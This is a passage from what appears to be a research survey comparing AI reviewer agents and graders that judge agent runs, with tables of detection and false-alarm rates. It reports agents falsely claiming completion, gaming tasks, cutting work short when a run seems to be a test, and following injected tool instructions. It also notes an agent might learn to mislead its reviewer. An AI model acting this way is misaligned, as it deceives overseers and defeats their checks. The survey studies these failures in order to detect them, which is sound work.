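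Both models caught more failures with tools and raised fewer false alarms. Averaged over the seven areas, GPT-5-mini caught 63% of failures without tools and 74% with them, and its false-alarm rate fell from 42% to 29%. DeepSeek improved mainly by rejecting good work less often. Its false-alarm rate fell from 33% to 15%, while its detection rate rose only from 62% to 66%.

PowerPoint had the largest gain in F1, all of it from fewer false alarms. GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate fell from 67% to 29%, while its detection rate fell slightly, from 86% to 84%. On Excel, it caught 91% of failures instead of 63% and rejected 25% of correct runs instead of 35%.

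With tools, DeepSeek's detection rate on deep search fell from 79% to 64%, but its F1 rose by 0.19 because its false-alarm rate fell from 49% to 17%. Even with tools, DeepSeek passed about half of the failed file-system runs and 57% of the failed database runs. A developer who used its verdicts as training rewards would reward many failed runs.

### Can tools make up for a weaker model?

In Shi and colleagues' results, tools appear to have brought two weaker models roughly level with a stronger one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools. With tools, GPT-5-mini scored 0.72 and DeepSeek scored 0.77, and the reported spreads of both overlap with Gemini's. These results don't support the paper's claim that their reviewers with tools consistently outperform the best models without them.

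The comparison also depends on the type of work. Gemini without tools beat GPT-5-mini with tools in both kinds of search and on file systems and databases. The two were level on PowerPoint and Word, and GPT-5-mini was ahead on Excel. DeepSeek's small overall lead over Gemini came almost entirely from the three office programs. The action log contained the least information about the result in these programs, so a stronger model had less evidence to use.

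The researchers tested four more models on a smaller set of tasks covering wide search, file systems and PowerPoint. Tools improved 11 of the 12 scores, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's file-system score fell from 0.70 to 0.63. The software around the model also affected the scores. The researchers rebuilt the reviewer in ReAct, a framework that makes the model write out its reasoning before each action. GPT-5-mini then scored 0.51 on wide search, below its 0.61 without tools, while DeepSeek's PowerPoint score rose to 0.95.

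### Which AJ-Bench gains exceed the run-to-run spread?

The average gains do. Each model gained about 0.13, while the reported spread of each average was below 0.02.

The results for individual areas are less certain. Shi and colleagues give 95% intervals based on the three runs. For GPT-5-mini, the intervals with and without tools do not overlap on deep search, PowerPoint, Word and Excel. For DeepSeek, they do not overlap on both kinds of search, on file systems and, very narrowly, on Postgres. Deep search is the only area where the gain is clear for both models. Tools may still have made a difference where the intervals overlap, because three runs give only a rough estimate. For example, DeepSeek's interval on PowerPoint with tools runs from 0.67 to 0.99. GPT-5-mini's gain of 0.02 on Postgres, however, is well within the margin of error.

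These intervals reflect only the variation between repeated reviews of the same work. The Word results come from 24 runs, so a different selection of tasks could change them considerably.

A reviewer can also be consistent from run to run without being accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several ways to score 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. A single-call grader gave the same verdict on 98% of episodes when run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56%. In most of the disagreements, the grader passed episodes that the benchmark failed. The grader wasn't necessarily wrong each time, since the benchmark's scoring can also be wrong.

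### Five reviewers on one model

PA100, the main test of SAURON by Sanayei and colleagues, compares five complete designs. All five run on the same model. The test's 100 episodes come from an internal collection of 700, in which Claude Opus 4.8 works as a personal assistant on requests such as auditing a user's subscriptions. Two people judged each of the 2,586 criteria with full access to the trace and the final state. They agreed on 95% of the criteria, and a senior annotator decided the rest.

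The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. All five reviewers also see the agent's closing message. F1 here treats unmet criteria as the positive class. The false-alarm rates are approximate because they depend on an estimate of how many criteria were met.

| Reviewer | Other evidence available | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Final state and trace | 97% | 2% | 0.96 |
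| Gandalf | Final state | 94% | 4% | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | Before-and-after snapshots | 92% | 4% | 0.92 |
| Autorubric | None | 83% | 31% | 0.65 |
| 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 86% | 60% | 0.52 |

The 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge came last even though it could inspect both the final state and the trace. It caught slightly more failures than Autorubric, which reads only the answer. But it also marked 1,093 met criteria as unmet, compared with 44 for SAURON.

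The likely reason is that it looked at very little of the evidence. It kept the fixed workflow designed for small code projects. Over the whole test it read 2.3 million input tokens, less than half as many as Autorubric, while Gandalf read 147 million. A reviewer that fails to find the relevant record can easily conclude that the agent didn't do the work. The higher score on process criteria (0.82) than on outcome criteria (0.46) fits this explanation, because it had a module for searching the trace.

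Zhuge and colleagues expected new prompts and a revised workflow to be enough to adapt their system to other fields, and recommended designing a version for each field. Sanayei and colleagues used the released workflow, with an adapter to convert the data. Their result therefore shows that the design transfers poorly without changes, but not how well a redesigned version would do.

Archipelago tied with Gandalf because its packet contained most of the information it needed. Outcomes account for 84% of the criteria, and the snapshots already contain the answers to many of these, so a reviewer gains little from being able to search. Across the eight models the researchers tried, Gandalf scored higher than Archipelago on four, lower on two, and the same on two.

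Autorubric's results show that a better model helps little when the evidence is missing. Switching from the lightweight GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol raised its F1 from 0.64 to 0.65. Its best F1 with any model was 0.70, while SAURON reached 0.91 with Luna. On AJ-Bench, a strong model without tools could compete with weaker models that had them, but most of the graders without tools could still read a log of what the agent had done.

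### How far to trust the PA100 ranking

Sanayei and colleagues built both SAURON and the test set. They used 50 other episodes from the same collection to choose SAURON's evidence types and search budgets, and fixed its design before the test. The competing reviewers ran mostly with their default settings and were not tuned for personal-assistant work.

SAURON also has detailed instructions on how to interpret criteria. For example, if a criterion requires negative numbers to appear in parentheses and the document has no negative numbers, SAURON counts the criterion as met. Another reviewer could find the same evidence and reach the opposite verdict. Such choices matter when accuracy is this high. SAURON disagreed with the human labels on 65 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion. Part of its lead over Gandalf may come from these instructions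 rather than from better evidence.

The paper reports only one run for each combination of reviewer and model, so we can't tell whether SAURON's 0.04 lead over Gandalf with GPT-5.6 Sol is larger than the variation between runs. SAURON did beat Gandalf on all eight models, by 0.01 to 0.05. If the two were equally good, the chance of that would be about 1 in 256. But the difference on Claude Sonnet 5 was tiny, with 144 errors for SAURON and 148 for Gandalf. The gap between Gandalf and Autorubric is much less likely to be due to chance, since it was at least 0.19 on every model.

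### Other comparisons

*OpenComputer* compares scripted tests with a model that can choose what to look at, but only within the recording of a run. The model first reads the agent's reasoning and actions to select the steps most likely to contain evidence. On 120 desktop tasks, the model's verdict matched the human verdict on 95, while the scripts, which query the final state, matched on 113. The model missed errors that are almost invisible on the screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the model matched on 92% and the scripts on 97%, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task.

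A judge without tools can also improve a lot when its evidence is better prepared. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, a separate step extracts the relevant evidence from the screenshots for the judge. With the same judge and runs, agreement with humans was 89–97% on the extracted evidence and 58–72% on the raw screenshots. That difference is at least as large as the one between the two reviewers on DevAI.

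Some developers already use reviewer agents at scale. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a family of computer-use models and the evaluator that helped select their training data. The evaluator retrieves saved steps and files, and can inspect the live workspace through a shell, a browser or the graphical interface. To check an exported PDF, for instance, it confirms that the file exists, then opens it and compares the contents with the source. The developers used its verdicts to choose more than 100,000 runs for the first stage of training. Their account of its design doesn't give an error rate or compare it with the same model working without tools. For the later stages, which use fewer, more carefully chosen tasks, they required runs to pass scripted tests or used such tests to score new attempts.

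## Which mistakes does each kind of reviewer catch?

A good overall score can hide a type of mistake that a reviewer almost never catches. Researchers look for such gaps with fault injection. They plant a known mistake in a copy of a run, then have the reviewer judge both the faulty copy and a clean one. Sanayei and colleagues built one such test, PAFault. Its runs come from the same personal-assistant collection as PA100, but the episodes are different. It has 637 pairs, grouped by type of fault into 13 families of 49.

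### How PAFault works

Each pair consists of a faulty copy, a control and one criterion aimed at the fault. In the "drop call" family, for instance, the researchers deleted a successful tool call and its result from the trace, and the criterion requires that call to have succeeded. The right verdict is "unmet" for the faulty copy and "met" for the control. The overall score is

$$\Delta_{\text{fault}} = \frac{1}{13}\sum_{f=1}^{13}(D_f - F_f)$$

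where $D_f$ is the share of faulty copies in family $f$ that the reviewer judges correctly, and $F_f$ is the share of controls that it judges wrongly.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate matters because a reviewer can flag many faulty runs without noticing what is wrong with them. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in a simulated customer-support agent's work. For four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it scored zero on all four types.

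In two PAFault families, the agent has done nothing wrong. For "blameless failure", the researchers replaced a tool's successful result with a service error. The criterion requires only that the agent attempted the action, so the original and the altered copy both meet it. For "instruction–grader mismatch", they reversed a criterion that the agent had met, so that it required the opposite of what the user wanted. The reviewer should mark the reversed criterion as unmet.

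The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. Every reviewer also sees the agent's answer.

| Reviewer | Other evidence available | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Final state and trace | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric with trace | Full trace | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf with trace | Final state and full trace | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
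| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | Before-and-after snapshots | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

A reviewer that always answered "met" would score 0.08, because it would get every blameless-failure pair right and score zero on the other 12 families. Archipelago and Gandalf without the trace scored about the same. Many of the planted faults are visible only in the trace, which neither had access to. On PA100, where most criteria concern the result, both scored 0.92.

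### False claims of completion

An airline agent may tell a customer that it has sent a $686 refund to their card when the database contains no refund. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. On tau2-bench, it made up 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, agents reported success in 76% of the failed runs in which they gave an explicit status.

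Advani gave five model judges the traces from tau2-bench and asked whether the agent had completed the task. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification. The judges gave higher completion scores to runs that ended in confident language, whatever the outcome. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

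The judges in that test included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports better results from six open-weight models on a simulated hospital records system. For one type of fault, Ghafouri deleted the request that placed an order but left the agent's claim to have placed it. When given the full trace, the models caught 80% of these faults on average.

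PAFault has two families of false claims. In "claim inject", the researchers added a sentence to the faulty answer about an action the agent never took, and one to the control answer about an action the trace confirms. In "false compliance claim", both answers contain the same denial that the agent sent anything outside, but the faulty trace contains a message that it sent outside. An answer-only grader therefore can't tell these two copies apart. SAURON scored at least 0.90 on both families.

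### Actions that changed nothing and values that disagree

A silent write failure leaves a value missing from the final state. In a "state mismatch", the value is there but differs from the one the agent reported. For example, the agent might report a savings goal of $20,000 when the stored goal is $2,000. A reviewer needs to see the final state to catch either fault.

| Family | SAURON | Archipelago | Gandalf with trace | Autorubric with trace |
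|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent write failure | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| State mismatch | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.27 | −0.94 |

Sanayei and colleagues interpret a negative score to mean that the reviewer flagged controls more often than faulty copies. This result is strange for Autorubric because the two copies differ only in the final state, which it cannot see. It should give both the same verdict and score about zero.

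Autorubric probably abstained. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a "cannot assess" verdict for work that doesn't contain enough information to judge a criterion. PAFault counts an abstention as a missed fault on one copy and a false alarm on the other, so a grader that abstained on every pair would score −1. If so, the −0.94 means that Autorubric almost always reported that it had too little evidence to judge. For a silent write failure, the trace shows a successful write, so the grader may have had less reason to abstain. The scoring rules support this explanation, but the paper doesn't confirm it. Abstention for lack of evidence also doesn't explain Gandalf's negative scores, since Gandalf could open the final state.

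These two families account for nearly all of SAURON's lead over the single-call grader with the trace. On the other 11 families, the published scores imply averages of 0.95 for SAURON, 0.94 for Autorubric, and 0.83 for Gandalf with the trace. So a strong model that reads the whole trace once can do about as well as the best reviewer agent on faults that appear in the trace.

Archipelago has the opposite pattern. Comparing snapshots makes a missing value easy to find. A wrong value is harder to find, perhaps because the snapshot still contains a plausible entry. Archipelago's average on the other 11 families is slightly below zero.

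An agent can also report a value that disagrees with what a tool returned. In Ghafouri's test, the hardest fault to catch was an answer or reasoning that cited a clinical value contradicting the patient's record. Even with the full trace, the six judges caught only 49% of these faults on average. A majority vote caught 35%, because most of the judges often missed the same case.

The judges needed the tool results to catch these errors, since otherwise they had nothing to compare the value with. Adding the results raised detection minus false alarms by 0.64, and then adding the agent's reasoning lowered it by 0.18. In a sample of 40 verdicts that passed a run as safe, the judge noted in nine explanations that the value contradicted the record but didn't treat this as a reason to fail the run.

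### Skipped or misordered steps

A clinical agent may have to check a lab result before it orders a drug. If it skips the check, the order and the final answer can look the same. Ghafouri deleted the check from 38 runs, and the benchmark's own grader passed all 38. When the six judges could read the trace, they caught 95% of these runs on average.

Mohammadi tested a similar fault, a refund issued without the required eligibility check. When the small model could see every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 50 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

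To simulate skipped and failed steps, PAFault deletes a call or replaces its successful result with an error. Its "reorder" family moves a call and its result to after the agent's final reply. SAURON scored 0.69 on this family, its lowest score on any family, while Autorubric with the trace scored a perfect 1.00. This may be because Autorubric reads all the events in order, while SAURON retrieves parts of the trace and has to pick the right two events to compare.

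PA100 shows how much the trace matters for ordinary criteria. A model sorted these criteria into 2,175 outcome and 411 process criteria, and the researchers agreed with 99% of the 200 labels they checked by hand. The table gives each group's F1 scores.

| Reviewer | Process, GPT-5.6 Sol | Outcome, GPT-5.6 Sol | Process, mean of 8 models | Outcome, mean of 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
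| Gandalf | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Autorubric | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

On average, SAURON leads Gandalf by only 0.01 on outcome criteria but by 0.07 on process criteria. This is consistent with only SAURON being able to read the trace. Still, Gandalf reached 0.90 on process criteria with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sanayei and colleagues note that some actions leave evidence in the final state and that a reviewer can infer others from the agent's answer. Such inferences work if the agent's account is honest. In PAFault, where the account is often false or incomplete, Gandalf's score without the trace was close to zero.

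The process and outcome columns aren't directly comparable, because the share of unmet criteria may differ between the two groups.

### Wrong arguments and invented tools

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists three errors that single-call graders may make when judging a trace. "Argument blindness" means missing a wrong value that the agent passed to a tool, such as the wrong city in a weather query. "Hallucination blindness" means missing a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The third error is preferring longer traces, even when the extra steps are redundant.

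BabelJudge has nine ways of damaging a correct trace to test for these weaknesses. They include changing an argument, removing a required one, swapping one tool for another, inserting an invented tool and padding the trace with repeated steps. The judge then has to choose the better trace from the original and the damaged version. However, KC reports no results for these tests. The published measurements cover ordinary text, judged by one 7-billion-parameter model.

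Other studies suggest that graders with the full trace can catch many wrong arguments. In Ghafouri's test, the six judges caught these shares of faults on average:

- an action on the wrong patient: 98%
- a dose ten times too high or too low: 93%
- the wrong unit: 99%
- the wrong code for a test, drug or referral: 95%

MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, a serious weakness that the averages don't show. The other five judges caught all nine.

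What a grader catches also depends on its instructions, so some misses that look like a limit of the model may come from the prompt. In one of Mohammadi's planted faults, the agent looked up the policy for an invented product code. In another, it fetched the order again instead of the policy. The small model caught every case of both when told to check each step. When it saw the same steps but was asked whether the reply gave any reason to suspect a fault, it caught 32 of 50 invented codes and 6 of 50 wrong tool calls.

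None of these studies reports a detection rate for invented tools. A developer doesn't need a model to check for them, since a short program can compare each call with the list of tools that exist.

### Shortcuts that game the task

An agent can also try to earn a good grade without doing the work. PAFault simulates several forms of this and some related misconduct:

- **Specification gaming:** The finished file is present, but the trace contains no sign of the action that should have produced it.
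- **Evaluation awareness:** The agent states that it cut the work short or misreported it because the run appeared to be a test.
- **Prompt injection:** A tool's output contains an instruction that conflicts with the task, and the agent follows it.
- **Unauthorized action:** The agent sends something to an outside party without a request from the user.

SAURON scored at least 0.90 on all four. Autorubric with the trace probably also did well on most of them, judging by its average. Specification gaming is hard for a snapshot grader to detect because the final files are the same in both copies.

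Passing these tests is easier than catching an agent that hides what it is doing. In the evaluation-awareness family, for instance, the agent admits to the shortcut in writing. Sanayei and colleagues simulated the evidence of each exploit and did not train an agent to deceive the reviewer. An agent that learned to exploit SAURON might leave less evidence or write text to mislead it.

### Errors visible in the answer

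Some failures are obvious from the request and the answer. For example, a customer asks for a refund, and the agent stops early and replies that it is still looking into it. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged all 50 faults of this type, but it also flagged 34% of the matching clean runs, so its score was 0.66. The judge that checked every step scored higher, at 0.96, because it raised no false alarms.

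Other errors are in the answer but don't look wrong. Mohammadi added a false promise to some replies, such as a claim to have canceled a subscription when the trace shows no cancellation. The judge that saw only the reply caught 16% of these, and the judge that saw every step caught 18%. The second judge caught one of the four promises, about a voucher, all eight times it appeared. But it rarely compared promises with the trace, and it caught the other three only once in 42 cases.

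Clinical answers raise the same problem. When Ghafouri's judges saw only the task and the final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from clean ones, even when the fault had changed the answer. A false lab value can be as plausible as the true one. A reviewer also needs a suitable view of the work to catch errors in its appearance or geometry, and the text of an answer can't provide one.

### Finding errors in real runs

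*TRAIL* (2025) tests reviewers on errors that agents actually made. It has 148 traces with 841 labeled errors in 21 categories. 117 of the traces come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and 31 come from SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks. The reviewer must identify each error's category and the span that contains it. A span is one recorded unit of the trace, such as a model call or tool call.

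Sanayei and colleagues compared SAURON with Gandalf and with TRAIL's own judge, which reads the whole trace in one call. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol, and none could inspect the original environment. In the table, "category F1" measures whether the reviewer found the right kinds of error. "Location" is the share of labeled spans the reviewer found, and "both" is the share it also categorized correctly.

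| Reviewer | GAIA: category F1 | GAIA: location | GAIA: both | SWE-bench: category F1 | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Gandalf | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| TRAIL's single-call judge | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

SAURON did best on every measure, and did so again with the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra. But it found the right span and category for fewer than half the errors in GAIA and about one in ten in SWE-bench. Gandalf could search the trace with its tools, yet it did little better than the single-call judge on GAIA.

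Citing wrong locations doesn't lower a reviewer's location score. SAURON may therefore gain on location by citing more spans than the others, but this can't explain its lead in category F1. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) also tests on TRAIL but defines location accuracy as the share of the reviewer's predicted spans that match a labeled error, so its results are not comparable with those in the table.

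### Are planted mistakes easier to catch?

The planted faults in PAFault are probably easier to find than mistakes in ordinary work. Each faulty copy has only one, and the criterion directs the reviewer to the relevant action or value. For faults in the final state, the researchers chose distinctive values that appeared only once in the original state, which makes these faults easier to find. In ordinary work, a reviewer may not know what kind of mistake to look for, and one mistake may lead to several others.

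Mohammadi found that the judge that checked every step caught planted faults much more often than natural ones. It caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. In 60 runs by a real model, a rule-based checker found 13 that were faulty, all because the agent had stopped too early, and the judge caught only six of them. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The planted early stops used a holding message, which was easier to recognize.

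Reviewers can also differ much less on natural mistakes than on planted ones. Dücker and colleagues tested four reviewers on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks, with labels from practicing bankers. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were wrong, counting both missed failures and false alarms. The last row covers 396 criteria from a separate set of personal-productivity tasks.

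| Type of check | Gandalf | Archipelago | Autorubric with trace | 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute a figure from its inputs | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 19.3 |
| Compare a value with the brief or source | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| Follow a value between sheets or files | 15.4 | 14.5 | 14.1 | 28.8 |
| Apply accounting conventions | 10.9 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 23.9 |
| All banking criteria | 9.2 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
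| All productivity criteria | 5.3 | 21.8 | 7.6 | 19.8 |

On the banking tasks, Gandalf's error rate was only about two percentage points lower than that of the single-call grader with the trace. Following a value between files was difficult for all four reviewers, and Gandalf did slightly worse than two of the others. Archipelago was close to Gandalf on banking tasks but far behind on productivity tasks. Many of the productivity tasks depend on whether the agent sent a message or created an event, and Dücker and colleagues suggest that snapshots capture evidence of these actions less well.

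SAURON's 97% is not an estimate of how many mistakes it would catch in everyday use, because PAFault gives each family of faults the same weight, while real agents make some mistakes far more often than others. Most real runs may also contain no serious fault. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

### Which evidence exposes which error?

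The last column lists the reviewers with access to the evidence. A reviewer may still fail to use it, as the false promises and clinical values show.

| Type of error | Evidence needed | Reviewers that can see it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of completion | Trace if the agent never acted; final state if the action failed | Graders with the trace for missing actions; snapshot graders for failed ones; reviewer agents with access to both |
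| Action that changed nothing | Final state | Snapshot graders and reviewer agents that open the final state |
| Stored value that differs from the reported one | Report and final state | Snapshot graders if they also receive the report; reviewer agents that open the final state |
| Reported value that contradicts a tool result | Report and tool results | Graders and reviewer agents with the full trace |
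| Skipped or misordered step | Trace | Graders and reviewer agents with the trace |
| Wrong tool or argument | Request and trace | Graders and reviewer agents with the trace |
| Invented tool | Trace and list of available tools | Graders and reviewer agents with both; a simple program |
| Shortcut that games the task | Usually the trace, sometimes also the final state | Graders with the trace for many cases; reviewer agents with both for the rest |
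| Answer that plainly fails the request | Request and answer | All reviewers |
| Visual or geometric error | A suitable view of the work | Graders given the right image; reviewer agents that can render or measure the work |

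## Does the gain come from investigating or from seeing more evidence?

Unlike a single-call grader, a reviewer agent usually chooses what to inspect over several steps and sees evidence that the grader never receives. On AJ-Bench, for example, the tools that raised both main models' scores also gave them access to files, databases and screens missing from the grader's packet. The higher scores therefore don't show that choosing what to inspect helps. If most of the gain comes from the extra evidence, a developer could add that evidence to the packet and still ask for a verdict in one call.

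### How to separate the two

A fair test would vary the evidence and the number of steps independently. For the agent that typed in new sales figures but never saved the workbook, this gives four possible reviewers:

| | One call | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply only** | A grader reads "done" and decides | A grader reads "done", drafts a verdict and then reviews its own reasoning |
| **Reply and saved workbook** | A grader reads both and decides | A reviewer reads the reply, opens the workbook and follows up on what it finds |

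Comparing the rows shows the effect of the extra evidence, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the extra steps. In this example, the whole gain comes from seeing the workbook. A reviewer with only the word "done" can't discover the old figures by reasoning longer, but a single-call grader can find them once the file is in the packet.

But a single-call grader can see the workbook only if someone knows to include it. In a large project, a developer may not know which of several hundred files will matter, and a test has no result until someone runs it. In such cases, a reviewer has to investigate to get the evidence, so the benefit of investigating can't be fully separated from the benefit of seeing more evidence.

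Most published studies compare only two or three of these four reviewers, and often change the instructions or the model as well.

### What SAURON loses without each part

Sanayei and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SAURON one at a time and measured the effect on 860 decisions. Of these, 506 were criteria from 20 of the PA100 episodes and 354 came from PAFault, the test with planted mistakes. The full system scored 0.96 F1 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

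| Change to SAURON | Change in F1 | Relative cost | Relative number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 1.00× | 1.03× |
| Whole trace in context instead of queries | +0.01 | 3.03× | 2.65× |
| No briefing | 0.00 | 1.15× | 1.16× |
| No claim checking | −0.03 | 0.60× | 0.82× |
| Separate session for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63× | 2.55× |

Access to the trace mattered most. If a little over a third of the criteria were unmet, as the makeup of the test suggests, the full system made about 25 errors and the version without the trace made about 120. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because 41% of the decisions came from PAFault, where many of the faults are visible only in the trace.

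Searching the trace saved money but did not improve accuracy. The version that read the whole trace made perhaps six fewer errors, which could easily be chance. The traces were fairly short, with a median of 53 events in PA100, so searching might matter more for accuracy when a trace is too long for a model to read well.

This doesn't mean that a single call would have done as well, because the version with the whole trace in context was still an agent that could query the final state and open files over many turns. The planted faults that were visible in the trace give a closer comparison. On those, a single-call grader with the full trace scored about the same as SAURON.

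Claim checking had a smaller effect, equivalent to about 20 errors. Nearly all of it came from the faithfulness checker, a separate model call that compares a claim with the cited passage. This is some evidence that extra steps can help even with the same available sources. However, the investigator can also look for more evidence after a claim is rejected, so the benefit may not come from the checking alone.

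### What happens when evidence goes missing

Developers often shorten a trace to fit it into a packet. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured the effect by giving models different versions of the same record. The runs and the correct verdicts did not change. They used 2,203 items from four benchmarks and seven models, and shortened the records in three ways:

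- **Combined actions:** One high-level action replaced several tool calls and their results.
- **Delegation:** The record showed that the agent had handed work to another agent and received a result, but not how the other agent did the work.
- **Compaction:** A marker replaced part of the earlier history, while recent events stayed in full.

Of the judgments that were correct with the original record, 31% became wrong or unusable with combined actions, 31% with delegation and 20% with compaction. Restoring the missing details repaired 85.5% of these failures but spoiled 5.2% of the judgments that had remained correct.

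Some of the repairs were due to chance. In a follow-up with two models and two of the benchmarks, the researchers also tried asking the same question again without restoring anything, and restoring only the names and order of the actions. The table shows the percentage of failures each approach repaired.

| Model and benchmark | Ask again | Restore action names | Restore everything |
|---|---|---|---|
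| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentProcessBench | 22.5 | 42.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AgentProcessBench | 24.6 | 34.0 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ATBench | 33.1 | 53.9 | 81.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ATBench | 30.2 | 47.2 | 73.6 |

Asking the models again repaired up to a third of the failures, even though the researchers set them to vary their answers as little as possible. Restoring everything that had been removed raised the share of failures repaired by another 43 to 58 percentage points. The names of the actions helped, but their arguments and results helped more. A packet that lists only which tools an agent called therefore leaves out much of what a grader needs.

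The failure rate also rose, by 3 to 8 percentage points, when the researchers hid about 75% of the evidence in a selected part of the record instead of 25%.

### More turns and more reasoning

Shi and colleagues varied the limit on how many turns DeepSeek-V3.2 could take as a reviewer agent on AJ-Bench. Its F1 rose with the limit on every type of task they tested, and the largest gains came when the limit was low. F1 improved most on Word and PowerPoint tasks. But each extra turn also gave the reviewer another chance to collect evidence, so this test can't show whether the gains came from seeing more evidence or from working in steps.

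Changing the amount of reasoning is a cleaner test, because the tools and the environment stay the same. GPT-5-mini scored 0.72 at low reasoning effort, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.77 both with and without its thinking mode. On wide search, GPT-5-mini's score rose steadily with effort, from 0.66 to 0.74, but on Word it was 0.72 at low and medium effort and 0.64 at high. There were only 24 Word runs, so that drop could be chance. Overall, these results give no sign that more reasoning reliably makes a better reviewer.

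More evidence doesn't always help. On the office tasks, Shi and colleagues gave the reviewer screenshots, a text description of the on-screen elements, or both. Both together worked best for Excel, but screenshots alone worked best for Word. For PowerPoint, the text description alone did about as well as the combination.

### The same evidence with more steps

Sheshanarayana and Goli's study of shortened records also shows how extra steps affect accuracy when the evidence is complete. They compared four methods. In the first, the model made a single direct judgment. In the second, it identified the supporting evidence before deciding. In the third, it could request more of the record. The fourth added a separate call to audit the evidence-based verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy (in percent, with each class weighted equally) on the original records for two of the seven models.

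| Model and method | AgentProcessBench | ATBench | PlanRewardBench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, direct | 64.8 | 56.9 | 71.7 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, evidence first | 68.6 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, can request more | 61.9 | 57.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, with audit | 68.6 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct | 48.0 | 60.2 | 71.5 | 75.0 |
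| GPT-OSS-120B, evidence first | 43.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 75.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, can request more | 46.9 | 61.6 | 69.9 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with audit | 43.8 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 56.4 |

With Gemini 3.7 Flash, no method differed from the direct judgment by more than five points. With GPT-OSS-120B, the audit lowered the score on AgentDojo, a test of attacks that hide instructions in tool results, from 75.1 to 56.4.

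When the record was incomplete, the audit often left the model without a usable verdict. With combined actions, this happened in 39.9% of the cases that the audited method had originally judged correctly, while the corresponding figure for direct judgment was 0.7%. But the audited method gave fewer wrong verdicts, 9.4% compared with 15.8% for direct judgment. A reviewer that lacks evidence is right to be cautious, but in these cases it needed the missing details rather than a second review of the incomplete record.

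The method that could request those details had mixed results. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it lost fewer correct judgments than the direct method on all four benchmarks and with all three ways of shortening the record. On ATBench with combined actions, for instance, it lost 3.6%, compared with 10.9% for the direct method. With GPT-OSS-120B on AgentDojo, however, it lost 55.7%, compared with 15.1% for the direct method. These rates are only roughly comparable because each method starts from a different set of correct judgments. Still, they suggest that being able to gather evidence helps only if the model uses that ability well.

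The TRAIL results are stronger evidence that extra steps help, because Sanayei and colleagues gave SAURON, Gandalf and the benchmark's single-call judge the same recorded traces. SAURON found the right error categories more often than the single-call judge but cost about twice as much ($841 versus $405).

However, SAURON's instructions had a separate criterion for each error category, while the single-call judge used the benchmark's own prompt. Gandalf had the same criteria as SAURON but normally made only two calls per trace. Gandalf matched the single-call judge on GAIA and beat it on SWE-bench, so the criteria may explain part of SAURON's lead on SWE-bench. SAURON still beat Gandalf on both sets, which suggests that SAURON's longer investigation or claim checking also helped.

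### Simple judges of phone agents

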